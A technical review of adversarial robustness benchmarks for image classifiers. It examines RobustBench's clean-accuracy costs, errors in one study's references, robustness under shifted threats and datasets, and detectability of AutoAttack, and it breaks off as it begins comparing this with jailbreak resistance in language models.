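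RobustBench does not name the robust network in either ensemble. It is probably Wang and colleagues' 2023 model, the only unmodified WideResNet-70-16 listed that was trained with 50 million synthetic images. Compared with that model, MixedNUTS gains 1.94 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.98 points of robust accuracy. Adaptive Smoothing gains 1.98 points and loses 2.63. Both ensembles also take more computation, since every image passes through at least two large networks. The table marks both as using additional real images.

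Except for these two ensembles and Bartoldson and colleagues' record model, each of the 98 entries is worse than some other entry on both clean and robust accuracy. Moving from the record model to MixedNUTS gains 1.51 points of clean accuracy and loses 4.00 points of robust accuracy. This trade-off was much larger among entries dated up to 2020, where every model with clean accuracy above the 91.10% of Gowal and colleagues' model had a robust accuracy of 34.22% or less, over 31 points below that model's.

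## What robust models lose against ordinarily trained ones

Measuring how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust model requires a comparison with ordinarily trained models. The rise in the record holders' clean accuracy since 2018 doesn't show this loss. Bunzel, of Fraunhofer SIT and TU Darmstadt, made such a comparison for 186 RobustBench entries in July 2026. The measured loss depends heavily on which ordinarily trained model is used as the reference. One leading robust network is 1.5 points behind one reference and 6.3 points behind another. Several of Bunzel's references contain errors. After correction, robust models still lose accuracy on every track, but the loss on CIFAR has become much smaller for models trained with additional images.

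### The formula and the five references

For a robust model m with clean accuracy a_m and a vanilla reference accuracy r, Bunzel calculates

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}(m, r) = a_m - r$$

This is the model's accuracy cost, which is negative when the robust model is less accurate than the reference. The formula excludes robust accuracy because Bunzel thinks a combined score would hide the trade-off.

Bunzel's reason for the study is practical. A company might accept losing 2 points of accuracy in exchange for protection against attacks but reject losing 10, and it can't tell which loss it faces from a paper that reports 84% clean accuracy and no vanilla figure. Bunzel exaggerates how rare vanilla figures are, since Mądry and colleagues published one for their own network and RobustBench lists a vanilla model in its CIFAR-10 table.

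Bunzel uses five kinds of reference:

- The best vanilla accuracy on Papers with Code, a website that collects published benchmark scores.
- The median of the entries on that website.
- The median of its ten highest entries.
- The best accuracy published up to the robust model's own year.
- The published accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training. Where Bunzel found no such figure, he used a related network as a proxy.

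The table gives the mean accuracy cost on each track, in percentage points.

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Against best | Against median | Against top-10 median | Against year's best | Against same architecture or proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −11.79 | −11.92 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −7.50 | −7.70 | −3.50 |
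| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −27.19 | −29.40 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −16.73 | −17.76 | −8.52 |

On ImageNet, robust models lose almost twice as much accuracy against the best vanilla model as against the median one. The 105 vanilla entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest come from models that saw only one or a few examples per class. The CIFAR lists have just 20 to 22 entries because Hugging Face has trimmed them. Most of the CIFAR-10 entries are close to the maximum, so their median of 98.90% is a poor guide to the accuracy of the typical classifier in use.

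These means include many old and weak robust models. For the ten models with the highest AutoAttack accuracy on each track, the mean costs are:

| Track | Mean clean accuracy | Against best | Against median | Against top-10 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | 93.65% | −5.85 | −5.05 | −5.45 |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | 93.80% | −5.70 | −4.90 | −5.30 |
| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | 74.87% | −21.21 | −15.13 | −17.88 |
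| ImageNet ℓ∞ | 77.94% | −13.06 | −4.56 | −11.91 |

These medians exclude vanilla entries that Papers with Code marks as using extra training data, so they are slightly lower than those in the previous table.

A MeanSparse model ranks first by AutoAttack accuracy on all four tracks. Croce and colleagues now list the robust accuracy of these four models as 2.2 to 3.2 points lower, but this hardly changes how much clean accuracy they lose against ordinarily trained models, because each has almost the same clean accuracy as the same network without MeanSparse.

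### One network against several references

Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 from 2023 has 93.25% clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track. The next table compares it with Bunzel's references, RobustBench's vanilla model, and two networks from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016), which introduced the WideResNet.

| Vanilla reference | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
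| Best on Papers with Code, also the best up to 2023 | 99.50% | −6.25 |
| Top-10 median | 99.28% | −6.03 |
| Median | 98.90% | −5.65 |
| WideResNet-40-10 with dropout | 96.2% | −2.95 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.00% | −2.75 |
| WideResNet-40-8, Bunzel's proxy | 95.34% | −2.09 |
| RobustBench's vanilla WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | −1.53 |

The 6.25-point difference matters to someone who could deploy any classifier and cares only about unaltered images. On the 10,000 test images, the robust network makes 675 mistakes and the best ordinarily trained model makes 50. But the two models also differ in architecture and training data, so the difference is a poor measure of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy.

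Bunzel's year-matched reference measures how far a robust model was behind the best classifier available when the robust model appeared. For this network the gap is again 6.25 points, because the best CIFAR-10 score on the list has not changed since 2020.

The proxy is meant to show what a given architecture loses when it is trained adversarially. It does this badly for a WideResNet-70-16, because the proxy is a much smaller network.

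A narrower comparison is between the robust network and the vanilla model in the same RobustBench table. The vanilla model makes 522 mistakes and the robust network makes 29% more, a difference of 1.53 points in accuracy. But this vanilla model is 1.22 points less accurate than Zagoruyko and Komodakis's network, which has the same architecture. The way a vanilla model was trained can therefore change the measured loss in accuracy by almost as much as the 1.53-point difference itself.

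None of these differences isolates the effect of adversarial training. Wang and colleagues used 50 million synthetic images, while Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained on the 50,000 standard images for 200 epochs. A fair test would be to train the same WideResNet-70-16 on the same synthetic images without adversarial training. If that model's accuracy exceeded 96%, the loss from adversarial training would be larger than the difference in any of the lower rows. Bunzel lists training the missing ordinary versions as future work.

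The right baseline for a practical decision is the model the user would otherwise deploy. A company that already runs a large pretrained classifier could lose 6 points, while one restricted to a WideResNet could lose about 3.

### Errors in the architecture-matched references

Bunzel found a reference of this type for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these references are proxies. The WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million weights, while his proxy for it has about 36 million. The proxy also scores below the similarly sized WideResNet-28-10, partly because of image preprocessing. Its 95.34% comes from a set of experiments in which Zagoruyko and Komodakis first removed correlations between pixel values. The WideResNet-28-10 scored 95.83% in that set and 96.00% with simpler preprocessing. Even with identical preprocessing, the proxy was less accurate than a 22-layer network of the same width.

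An ordinarily trained WideResNet-70-16 would therefore probably score above 95.34%. If it scored 96.00%, the accuracy lost by Wang and colleagues' model would grow by about a third, from 2.09 to 2.75 points. The mean loss across the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track would grow by only about 0.1 points, since most entries use smaller networks.

The low proxy also explains an apparent success on the ℓ2 track. Bunzel reports that one robust model there beats its vanilla reference of 95.34% clean accuracy, by 0.40 points. Three models actually exceed that reference, with 95.74%, 95.54% and 95.51%. All three use a WideResNet-70-16, and none reaches 96.00%.

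A more serious error affects CIFAR-100. Bunzel reports that a MeanSparse model with 75.13% clean accuracy is 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies that the proxy's accuracy is 95.34%. That is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. Zagoruyko and Komodakis give no CIFAR-100 result for this network, and their best accuracy on that dataset is 81.7%. The largest loss in the same comparison, 34.48 points for a model with 60.86% clean accuracy, implies the same wrong figure for the proxy.

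Nine CIFAR-100 entries use a WideResNet-70-16, either alone, with an added operator, or in an ensemble. If the reference accuracy is wrong for all nine, replacing it with the 80.75% of a WideResNet-28-10 changes the track's mean accuracy difference from −17.47 to about −14.0 points.

Bunzel also reports means that exclude proxies and use only what he calls direct matches. These are −7.92 points for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, −4.04 for CIFAR-10 ℓ2, −13.96 for CIFAR-100 and −8.52 for ImageNet. He says excluding proxies narrows the range of losses. Only the CIFAR-100 mean becomes clearly smaller, and it ends up close to the corrected figure, so the narrowing is mostly due to the wrong reference.

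The direct CIFAR matches are the most reliable part of the study. Anyone can recalculate them from the published accuracies, and the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ mean depends little on which models are included. Four of its 41 models are failed defences, and removing them changes the mean only from −7.92 to −8.04 points. These four include the models with the smallest and largest accuracy gaps. Manifold regularization is 2.18 points below its reference but has almost no robustness, and k-winners-take-all is 15.76 points below.

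Even a comparison between networks of the same architecture depends on how the ordinary one was trained. The reference accuracy is 93.02% for a ResNet-18 and 95.11% for a PreActResNet-18, although the two networks are nearly identical and differ mainly in the order of operations within each block. This 2-point difference is large relative to the mean loss in accuracy of 8 points.

Bunzel counts all 30 ImageNet models as direct matches to their ordinarily trained references. However, Croce and colleagues list only 29 robust models on that track, plus an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean and 0% robust accuracy. Bunzel's mean clean accuracy of 73.12% is correct only if the ResNet-50 is included among the robust models. It must also be the one ImageNet model that he found to beat its reference, by 0.39 points. Removing it changes the mean difference in clean accuracy from −8.52 to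 about −8.8 points. About a third of the other models are ensembles or have modified layers, so their references are not exactly the same network.

### Pretrained models among the references

Robust models trained only on the standard images should be compared with ordinarily trained models under the same restriction. Bunzel tried to do this by recalculating the reference values from Papers with Code without the entries that the website marks as using additional data. The best accuracy stayed the same on every dataset, at 99.50% for CIFAR-10, 96.08% for CIFAR-100 and 91.00% for ImageNet.

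This is very unlikely to be right for ImageNet. The 91.00% belongs to CoCa, an "image-text foundation model" according to its paper's title. Such a model learns from images paired with text, and ImageNet has only class labels. Similarly, BiT-L, which led CIFAR-10 in 2019 with 99.37%, uses "Big Transfer", a method that trains a network on one large dataset and then adapts it to others.

Bunzel acknowledges that the website's label for additional data is imperfect, but the consequence is larger than he suggests. The label is wrong for the top ImageNet model, the kind of entry his second calculation was supposed to remove. His "no extra data" figures therefore should not be used to measure how much accuracy robust models lose at equal data. For CIFAR-10, the 96.2% that Zagoruyko and Komodakis reached with the standard images is a safer reference, although it comes from a single run in 2016 and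 newer training methods may do better.

### Extreme cases and wrong captions

The five-layer network with certified robustness loses the most clean accuracy in the study, 54.77 points on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track. Bunzel cites it as a sign that some robust models lose more clean accuracy than they retain in robust accuracy. That is true of this network, which is unusually small. Without it, the mean loss against the best vanilla model falls from 12.01 to 11.57 points.

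The smallest drop in clean accuracy on the same track is 4.27 points, for Adaptive Smoothing, which has 95.23% clean accuracy. Bunzel attributes it to MixedNUTS, whose 95.19% on RobustBench makes its drop 4.31 points. On ImageNet, the smallest drop against a median is 1.02 points, which matches MixedNUTS, with 81.48% clean accuracy. Bunzel attributes that one to a ConvNeXt-B, which has only 75.90%. MixedNUTS and Adaptive Smoothing are ensembles that add an accurate, fragile network to a robust one, so their small drops are not evidence that adversarial training now preserves almost all clean accuracy.

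Some captions contradict the results. One gives the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model as 64%, far below the mean of 87.49%. Another gives the median of the ten best vanilla ImageNet models as 93.58%, which is impossible if the best of them has 91.00%. A third gives a range of 4.8 to 7.8 points for direct matches on CIFAR-10, but the detailed results range from 2.18 to 15.76. The captions may come from an earlier version of the data. The tables are more trustworthy, as most of their figures agree with RobustBench.

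### The cost over time

The next table gives the mean clean accuracy of robust models by year, with the best accuracy published up to that year for an ordinarily trained model. The ImageNet track has no robust models dated 2018 or 2021.

| Year | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, robust mean | Vanilla best | Difference | ImageNet, robust mean | Vanilla best | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 93.57% | −6.43 | – | 80.62% | – |
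| 2019 | 86.99% | 99.37% | −12.38 | 62.56% | 87.54% | −24.98 |
| 2020 | 84.56% | 99.50% | −14.94 | 60.25% | 90.20% | −29.95 |
| 2021 | 88.39% | 99.50% | −11.11 | – | 90.20% | – |
| 2022 | 87.50% | 99.50% | −12.00 | 72.64% | 91.00% | −18.36 |
| 2023 | 93.16% | 99.50% | −6.34 | 75.88% | 91.00% | −15.12 |
| 2024 | 91.42% | 99.50% | −8.08 | 77.35% | 91.00% | −13.65 |

The CIFAR-10 columns understate the gap between robust models and the best vanilla model in 2018. Their vanilla reference for that year is 93.57%, which matches the score of a 110-layer residual network, but Zagoruyko and Komodakis had already reached 96.00% in 2016. The trimmed Papers with Code list seems to omit their result. With 96.00% as the reference, the 2018 gap grows from 6.43 points, which is about the same as in 2023, to 8.86.

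The yearly means also mix very different models. The apparent drop in 2024 comes from three entries trained without additional images, whose clean accuracy is between 85.31% and 86.54%. The other seven average 93.74%. Without the two ensembles among them, the average is 93.16%, the same as the 2023 mean.

The accuracy gap is easier to track within a single architecture. RobustBench lists 17 WideResNet-28-10 entries with robust accuracy above 50%, counting one with a modified activation function. On clean images, the 14 from 2019 to 2022 are 6.3 to 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinarily trained network, which scores 96.00%, and they improved only slightly over those years. The three from 2023 and 2024 are 2.3 to 3.8 points less accurate. The gap thus shrank by more than half, mostly between the 2022 and 2023 entries.

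All three recent models used 10 to 20 million synthetic images. The number of images cannot explain their advantage, since a 2021 model with the same architecture used 100 million and was still 8.50 points below the vanilla network. Better image generators are a likely cause of both this advantage and the rise in robust accuracy over the same period.

For robust models trained without additional images, the loss of clean accuracy has not shrunk since 2018. Mądry and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 had 87.14% clean accuracy that year. In 2024, "Data filtering for efficient adversarial training" reported 86.54% for the same architecture, with robust accuracy 13 points higher.

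The gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 may have kept narrowing since the leaderboard stopped growing. Wu and colleagues' 2025 vision transformer has a claimed clean accuracy of 95.76%, which would put it 0.24 points below the vanilla WideResNet-28-10 and 3.74 below the best vanilla model. But the transformer has a different architecture and was also trained on synthetic images, so the 0.24-point gap doesn't show that making it robust barely reduced its clean accuracy.

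On ImageNet, much of the improvement in robust models' clean accuracy comes from newer architectures. Two robust entries that use the same architecture, WideResNet-50-2, have clean accuracies of 68.46% (2020) and 68.76% (2024). Zagoruyko and Komodakis's ordinarily trained version reaches 78.1%, so the loss on this network fell only from 9.6 to 9.3 points. Users still benefit when robust models adopt better architectures, but those architectures also improve ordinarily trained models, so higher clean accuracy need not mean that adversarial training reduces accuracy less than before.

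### The cost by dataset

Several papers include WideResNet-28-10 models trained for more than one track, so datasets and threat models can be compared on the same architecture. The table shows each model's clean accuracy minus that of the ordinarily trained version, whose accuracy is 96.00% on CIFAR-10 and 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

| Year | Paper | CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
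| 2019 | Hendrycks and colleagues | – | −8.89 | −21.52 |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | −4.21 | −8.67 | −18.34 |
| 2022 | Pang and colleagues | – | −7.39 | −17.09 |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | −0.84 | −3.56 | −8.17 |
| 2024 | "Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss" | – | −3.84 | −6.90 |

In each paper, robust models lose about twice as many points on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, and they lose fewer under the ℓ2 threat model than under the ℓ∞ one. Bunzel found the same order, so his ranking of the CIFAR tracks holds despite the errors in his references. The loss also shrank on all three tracks after 2022, so the narrowing on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to be an accident of that dataset.

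Robust models lose more accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but their mistakes increase by a larger proportion on CIFAR-10. An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 mislabels 4.00% of CIFAR-10 images, and Wang and colleagues' robust version mislabels 7.56%, or 1.9 times as many. On CIFAR-100, the error rate rises from 19.25% to 27.42%, a factor of 1.4.

In direct matches on ImageNet, robust models lose a mean of 8.5 to 8.8 points, close to their loss on CIFAR-10. ImageNet is hard to include in this comparison, though, because its attacker may change each colour value by only half as much.

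### Networks trained with and without attacks

An experiment avoids most of these problems if one team trains both the ordinary and robust versions of each network. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) includes such results for four architectures on ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. It gives clean accuracy after ordinary training and after adversarial training at four values of ε, which are probably ℓ2 distances. The table shows the accuracy lost at each value, in percentage points.

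| Network | Vanilla accuracy | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.00% | +0.28 | −1.84 | −4.70 | −9.12 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 80.50% | −0.28 | −0.58 | −4.86 | −11.28 |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.30% | −0.06 | −1.14 | −2.10 | −7.04 |
| VGG-16 | 82.52% | −2.50 | −3.90 | −8.66 | −16.06 |

At the smallest ε, three of the four networks became more robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose from 45.92% to 73.60%, and its clean accuracy changed by less than sampling error. At ε = 3, every network lost at least 7 points of clean accuracy. The loss therefore depends strongly on how large an attack the model must withstand. The leaderboard cannot show this, because each track has a single ε.

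The drop in accuracy from robust training also depends on the architecture. The DenseNet-161 is less than a point more accurate than the VGG-16 after ordinary training, but 9.8 points more accurate after training at ε = 3. A mean drop over a whole track, like those Bunzel reports, therefore partly reflects which architectures researchers submitted.

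## What a fixed threat model leaves out

Each RobustBench track fixes one norm and one limit ε, so its scores measure only how well models handle changes of that kind and size. They indicate general robustness only if higher-scoring models also do better against other attacks and on other images. Researchers have checked this on hundreds of models and found that a high ℓ∞ score is a fairly good guide to robustness under other norms and on most other kinds of image. It is a very poor guide to robustness against some attacks that do not use a norm, such as those that shift pixels to new positions.

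### Small norms as a test problem

An attack on an image classifier reveals a weakness only if the altered picture still shows the same thing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that researchers adopted norm limits as a substitute for visual similarity. Anyone can check whether an altered image is within the limit, and the attacker can follow the gradient of a well-defined loss, so laboratories can compare their defences directly. Rando and colleagues call this a "toy" problem and point out that it remains largely unsolved. The top-scoring model on CIFAR-10 still fails on more than a quarter of the test images.

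Croce et al. and Rando et al. both describe small-norm robustness as necessary but not sufficient for broader robustness. A classifier that withstands every harmless alteration must also withstand the small ones, so a low score proves a weakness, but a high score does not rule out other weaknesses. Croce et al. add that small-norm robustness has uses outside security. For example, it can make networks easier to interpret and adapt to new tasks.

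The main objection is that a real attacker has no reason to stay within ε. Raising every colour value by 9/255 exceeds the limit of 8/255, and so does shifting a sharp-edged picture sideways by one pixel, yet few people would notice either change. Bartoldson and colleagues also found in a human study that some changes within the limit make a picture unrecognisable. The limit therefore excludes many changes that don't affect people's ability to recognise a picture and allows some that do, so even the claim that small-norm robustness is necessary is only approximately true.

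Another objection is that results on CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images may not hold for larger photographs.

Neither objection shows how misleading the scores are in practice. If the models rank in the same order under other attacks and on other images, the 8/255 limit is a convenient proxy even though no real attacker obeys it.

### RobustBench models on other tests

As a first check, Croce and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of the models in their collection on three variants of CIFAR-10: one with common corruptions, one with newly collected test images, and one with images from a different source. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher clean accuracy on all three. On corrupted images, the models trained against ℓ2 attacks improved most. When they ran AutoAttack on the variants, robust accuracy there also rose with robust accuracy on the original test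 set.

The results were less favourable for calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so predictions given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error, which is the average mismatch, was 4% for the vanilla model, 21% on average for the ℓ∞ models and 70% for the worst of them. Most of the robust models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied.

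A user can correct much of this miscalibration by dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes the probabilities but not the predicted class. For most robust models the best constant was below one, which makes the probabilities more extreme. The correction reduced the difference in calibration between the robust models and the vanilla model but did not remove it. ℓ2 models were sometimes better calibrated than the vanilla model before the correction, but not after it.

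ℓ∞ models were also worse than the vanilla model at signalling, through low confidence, that a picture belonged to none of the ten classes. Additional data improved this ability in ordinary training but not in robust training. ℓ2 models did about as well as the vanilla one. A user who relies on a classifier's confidence to decide when a person should take over could therefore be worse off with a model from the top of the ℓ∞ table, at least without recalibration.

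Robust accuracy also varies between classes. Croce and colleagues found that it was generally more even across classes in models with higher scores, although it was particularly low for pictures of deer under ℓ∞ attacks.

### Nine kinds of attack

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total. Three types use the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The others change colours, shift pixels, stretch the image elastically, alter it through JPEG compression (two types), or limit the LPIPS distance, which is meant to match human perception better than a norm does.

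A plain average of accuracies would depend on how many very strong attacks the set contains. Dai and colleagues therefore compared each model with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on the very attack in the test. If the specialist keeps 60% accuracy under an attack and the model keeps 30%, the model gets 50 for that attack. Write acc(h, P) for the accuracy of model h under attack P and acc*(P) for the specialist's accuracy. The two overall scores, called competitiveness ratios, are

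$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100\cdot \operatorname*{mean}_{P}\,\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}, \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100\cdot \min_{P}\,\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

These are the top three models on each measure:

| Ranking | Trained against | Network | Clean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, with additional data | WideResNet-28-10 | 88.87% | 67.76 |
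| Average, 2nd | ℓ2 attacks, with 1 million synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average, 3rd | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | WideResNet-28-10 | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case, 1st | LPIPS attacks, with regularization | ResNet-50 | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case, 2nd | LPIPS attacks | ResNet-50 | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Worst case, 3rd | No attacks (manifold regularization) | ResNet-18 | 72.14% | 2.47 |

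The average scores support using small norms. A model by Rebuffi and colleagues trained against a single ℓ2 attack came second, 2.32 points behind a model trained against three norms. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest, and no model scored more than 38.48 against elastic attacks or 50.35 against StAdv, which shifts individual pixels.

The worst-case scores are close to zero for every model. A specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the best model's score of 3.30 means that it had at most 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack. With ten classes, a classifier that gave every picture the same label would have 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing. It would score at least 10 and lead the worst-case ranking. Scores this low show that no defence covers all the attacks, but we can't use them to tell which defence comes closest.

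Manifold regularization's third place in the worst-case ranking also calls for caution. To save time, Dai and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four components for the norm attacks and left out Square, which works when gradients are misleading. Manifold regularization is also one of the five defences with almost no robustness in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table. The model in that table has about 91% clean accuracy, so it is not the one Dai and colleagues tested, but its poor result makes it more likely that they overestimated the method's robustness.

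Larger networks helped less here than they do on RobustBench. Dai and colleagues trained ResNets of four sizes against LPIPS attacks, and the two smaller ones generally had higher clean accuracy and higher competitiveness ratios than the two larger ones. They suggest that large networks overfit to the type of attack they see in training. Adding 1 million synthetic images to a ResNet-18 raised its average score to 69.14 but hardly affected the worst case. Dai and colleagues say that 69.14 is better than any score on their leaderboard, but also that these experiments used attacks requiring less compute and that the results are not directly comparable.

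*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models. MultiRobustBench's results point in the same direction, but the 23.5-point figure has less support and comes from the designer of the testing software.

### Rank under other attacks and on other pictures

Sixteen models are too few to show whether RobustBench's ranking persists. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 in *OODRobustBench*. They took 187 from RobustBench and other published work and trained the other 519 themselves. On the project's website, they criticize RobustBench's own analysis of distribution shift for covering only three shifts and 39 models, all ResNets or WideResNets.

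The benchmark changes either the test images or the attack. A dataset shift changes only the images. For CIFAR-10, there are four alternative image collections and 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. With the original test set, this makes 80 evaluations per model, which is too many to run with AutoAttack. Li and colleagues therefore used the MM5 attack, which is about 32 times faster and gave similar results in their checks.

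Under a threat shift, the test images stay the same and the attack changes. Models trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 are tested against six others: ℓ∞ at 12/255, ℓ2 at 0.5, the colour attack ReColor, StAdv, and two attacks, PPGD and LPA, that use the LPIPS distance.

For models trained on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points under dataset shift and 18 under threat shift. CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 attacks lost 20 points under dataset shift and 42 under threat shift. On ImageNet, the losses were 27 and 22 points, respectively.

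The next table gives selected CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ results from a ranking of 396 models. "Shifted rank" orders models by their average robust accuracy under the two kinds of shift.

| Model | Original robust accuracy | Under dataset shift | Under threat shift | Original rank | Shifted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
| Adaptive Smoothing | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 | 1 |
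| Rebuffi and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.7% | 42.6% | 33.6% | 5 | 9 |
| Helper-based adversarial training | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% | 76 | 99 |
| One step with a random start | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 111 | 112 |

Most models stay near their original position in the ranking. For the 20 models that Li and colleagues list, Spearman's coefficient between the original and shifted rankings is 0.82, and it rises to 0.95 when the hypersphere embedding model is excluded. That model, which normalizes the features and weights in a network's last layer, moves up 67 places because of its results against the new attacks. Helper-based adversarial training drops 35 places, partly because its robust accuracy falls by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with 9 for the average model.

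Li and colleagues conclude that returns are diminishing, because the most robust models lose the most under shift. They do lose more in percentage points. Averaged over both kinds of shift, the leader loses 30.6 points of robust accuracy and the last model in the table loses 18.3. But the two models keep almost the same share of their robust accuracy, 57% and 58%. The gains carry over at a reduced rate, with the leader's advantage over the last model falling from 27.4 points on the original test to 19.1 under dataset shift and 11.0 under threat shift.

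How well the original score predicts the shifted one depends on the shift. Li and colleagues measured this with R², the share of the variation between models that a straight line accounts for:

- For most dataset shifts, R² was above 0.9. It was lower for noise, fog, contrast and two of the alternative image collections. On these, the models that departed most from the line were mainly the stronger ones, so the leaderboard is least informative about the models near its top.
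- For a larger ε or a different norm, R² was above 0.7.
- For ReColor, the original score was also a good predictor.
- For StAdv and LPA, R² was close to zero for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models.

A rise in the record therefore usually means better resistance to larger changes, other norms and colour changes, but it indicates almost nothing about resistance to StAdv and LPA. Models trained directly against perceptual attacks have the opposite strengths. A ResNet-50 trained this way, with an added regularization term, kept 55.0% accuracy on average against the four attacks without a norm, while a ResNet-18 with ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training kept 19.1%. On the usual ℓ∞ test, the ResNet-50 kept 29.4% and the ResNet-18 kept 49.4%, so RobustBench would place the ResNet-50 near the bottom.

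The corruptions track is no substitute for these tests. Its leading model, CARD-Deck, had 83.5% accuracy under dataset shift without an attacker, but only 1.0% robust accuracy on the standard images.

Li and colleagues extended their fitted lines to predict that a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ test would reach 66% under dataset shift and 52% under threat shift. For ImageNet, the predictions are 43% and 52%. They extrapolated about 30 points beyond the best CIFAR-10 model they tested and assumed that future methods will resemble past ones. Some methods already depart from the trend. Under threat shift, hypersphere embedding scored 16 points above the fitted line and Adaptive Smoothing scored 9 points above it.

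Those two exceptions may be less impressive than they look. ReColor, StAdv, PPGD and LPA each run with fixed settings, and there is no ensemble like AutoAttack to catch their failures. A model can score well because an attack works badly on it, as often happened with ℓ∞ defences before 2020. Tests outside the norms therefore add variety but are somewhat less reliable.

### Are AutoAttack's images realistic?

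Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the leaderboard's attacker is in one respect too strong, whereas the criticism so far is that it is too limited. They say AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 alters images so heavily that a simple detector would stop it in practice.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns. Adversarial changes leave traces in these patterns, and a standard classifier, such as a random forest, learns to recognise them. Lorenz and colleagues then counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector:

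$$\text{success under detection} = \text{attack success rate} \times \text{share of attacked images the detector misses}$$

The four attacks targeted WideResNet-28-10 networks with ordinary training. The table shows how often each attack both fooled the network and evaded a random forest detector that examined the input images. Without the detector, every attack succeeded on more than 99% of images.

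| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 11.00% | 4.33% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 11.67% | 4.33% |
| DeepFool | 53.33% | 53.00% | 48.33% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 42.67% | 48.33% | 46.00% |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the detector did little better than guessing on their images. AutoAttack and PGD can use the whole limit, which makes their changes easier to detect. Their images became even easier to detect as the width grew from 32 to 64 pixels, but the detector still missed nearly half of the images from DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. Lorenz and colleagues also tried AutoAttack with smaller limits and report that DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner still did better against the detector.

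The results show that AutoAttack is a poor model of an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but not that its scores are wrong. Robust accuracy counts an image that is misclassified after a tiny change the same as one that needs the full eight steps, so AutoAttack only has to find one change that works.

Using an ordinarily trained network as the target also favours the argument, because such a network fails under changes far smaller than 8/255, which leaves plenty of room for subtler attacks. Fooling a robust network takes larger changes, so the images from DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner would probably become easier to detect too.

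The CIFAR-10 detector caught all of AutoAttack's images, but its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 96.31%. If half of the test images were unaltered, it wrongly rejected nearly 8% of the unaltered ones. Recent WideResNet-28-10 models lose less clean accuracy than that in exchange for robustness. The attacks in the table also weren't designed to evade the detector, whereas Tramèr and colleagues defeated a different detector with attacks that were designed to evade it.

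### What changes with language models

Much of the research on adversarial attacks now concerns large language models. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with serious crimes, and an input that gets a model to comply anyway is called a jailbreak. A leaderboard could rank models by how well they resist jailbreaks, but nearly every part of the measurement would have to change.

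| | RobustBench | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the input | A norm and a maximum ε | None that researchers agree on |
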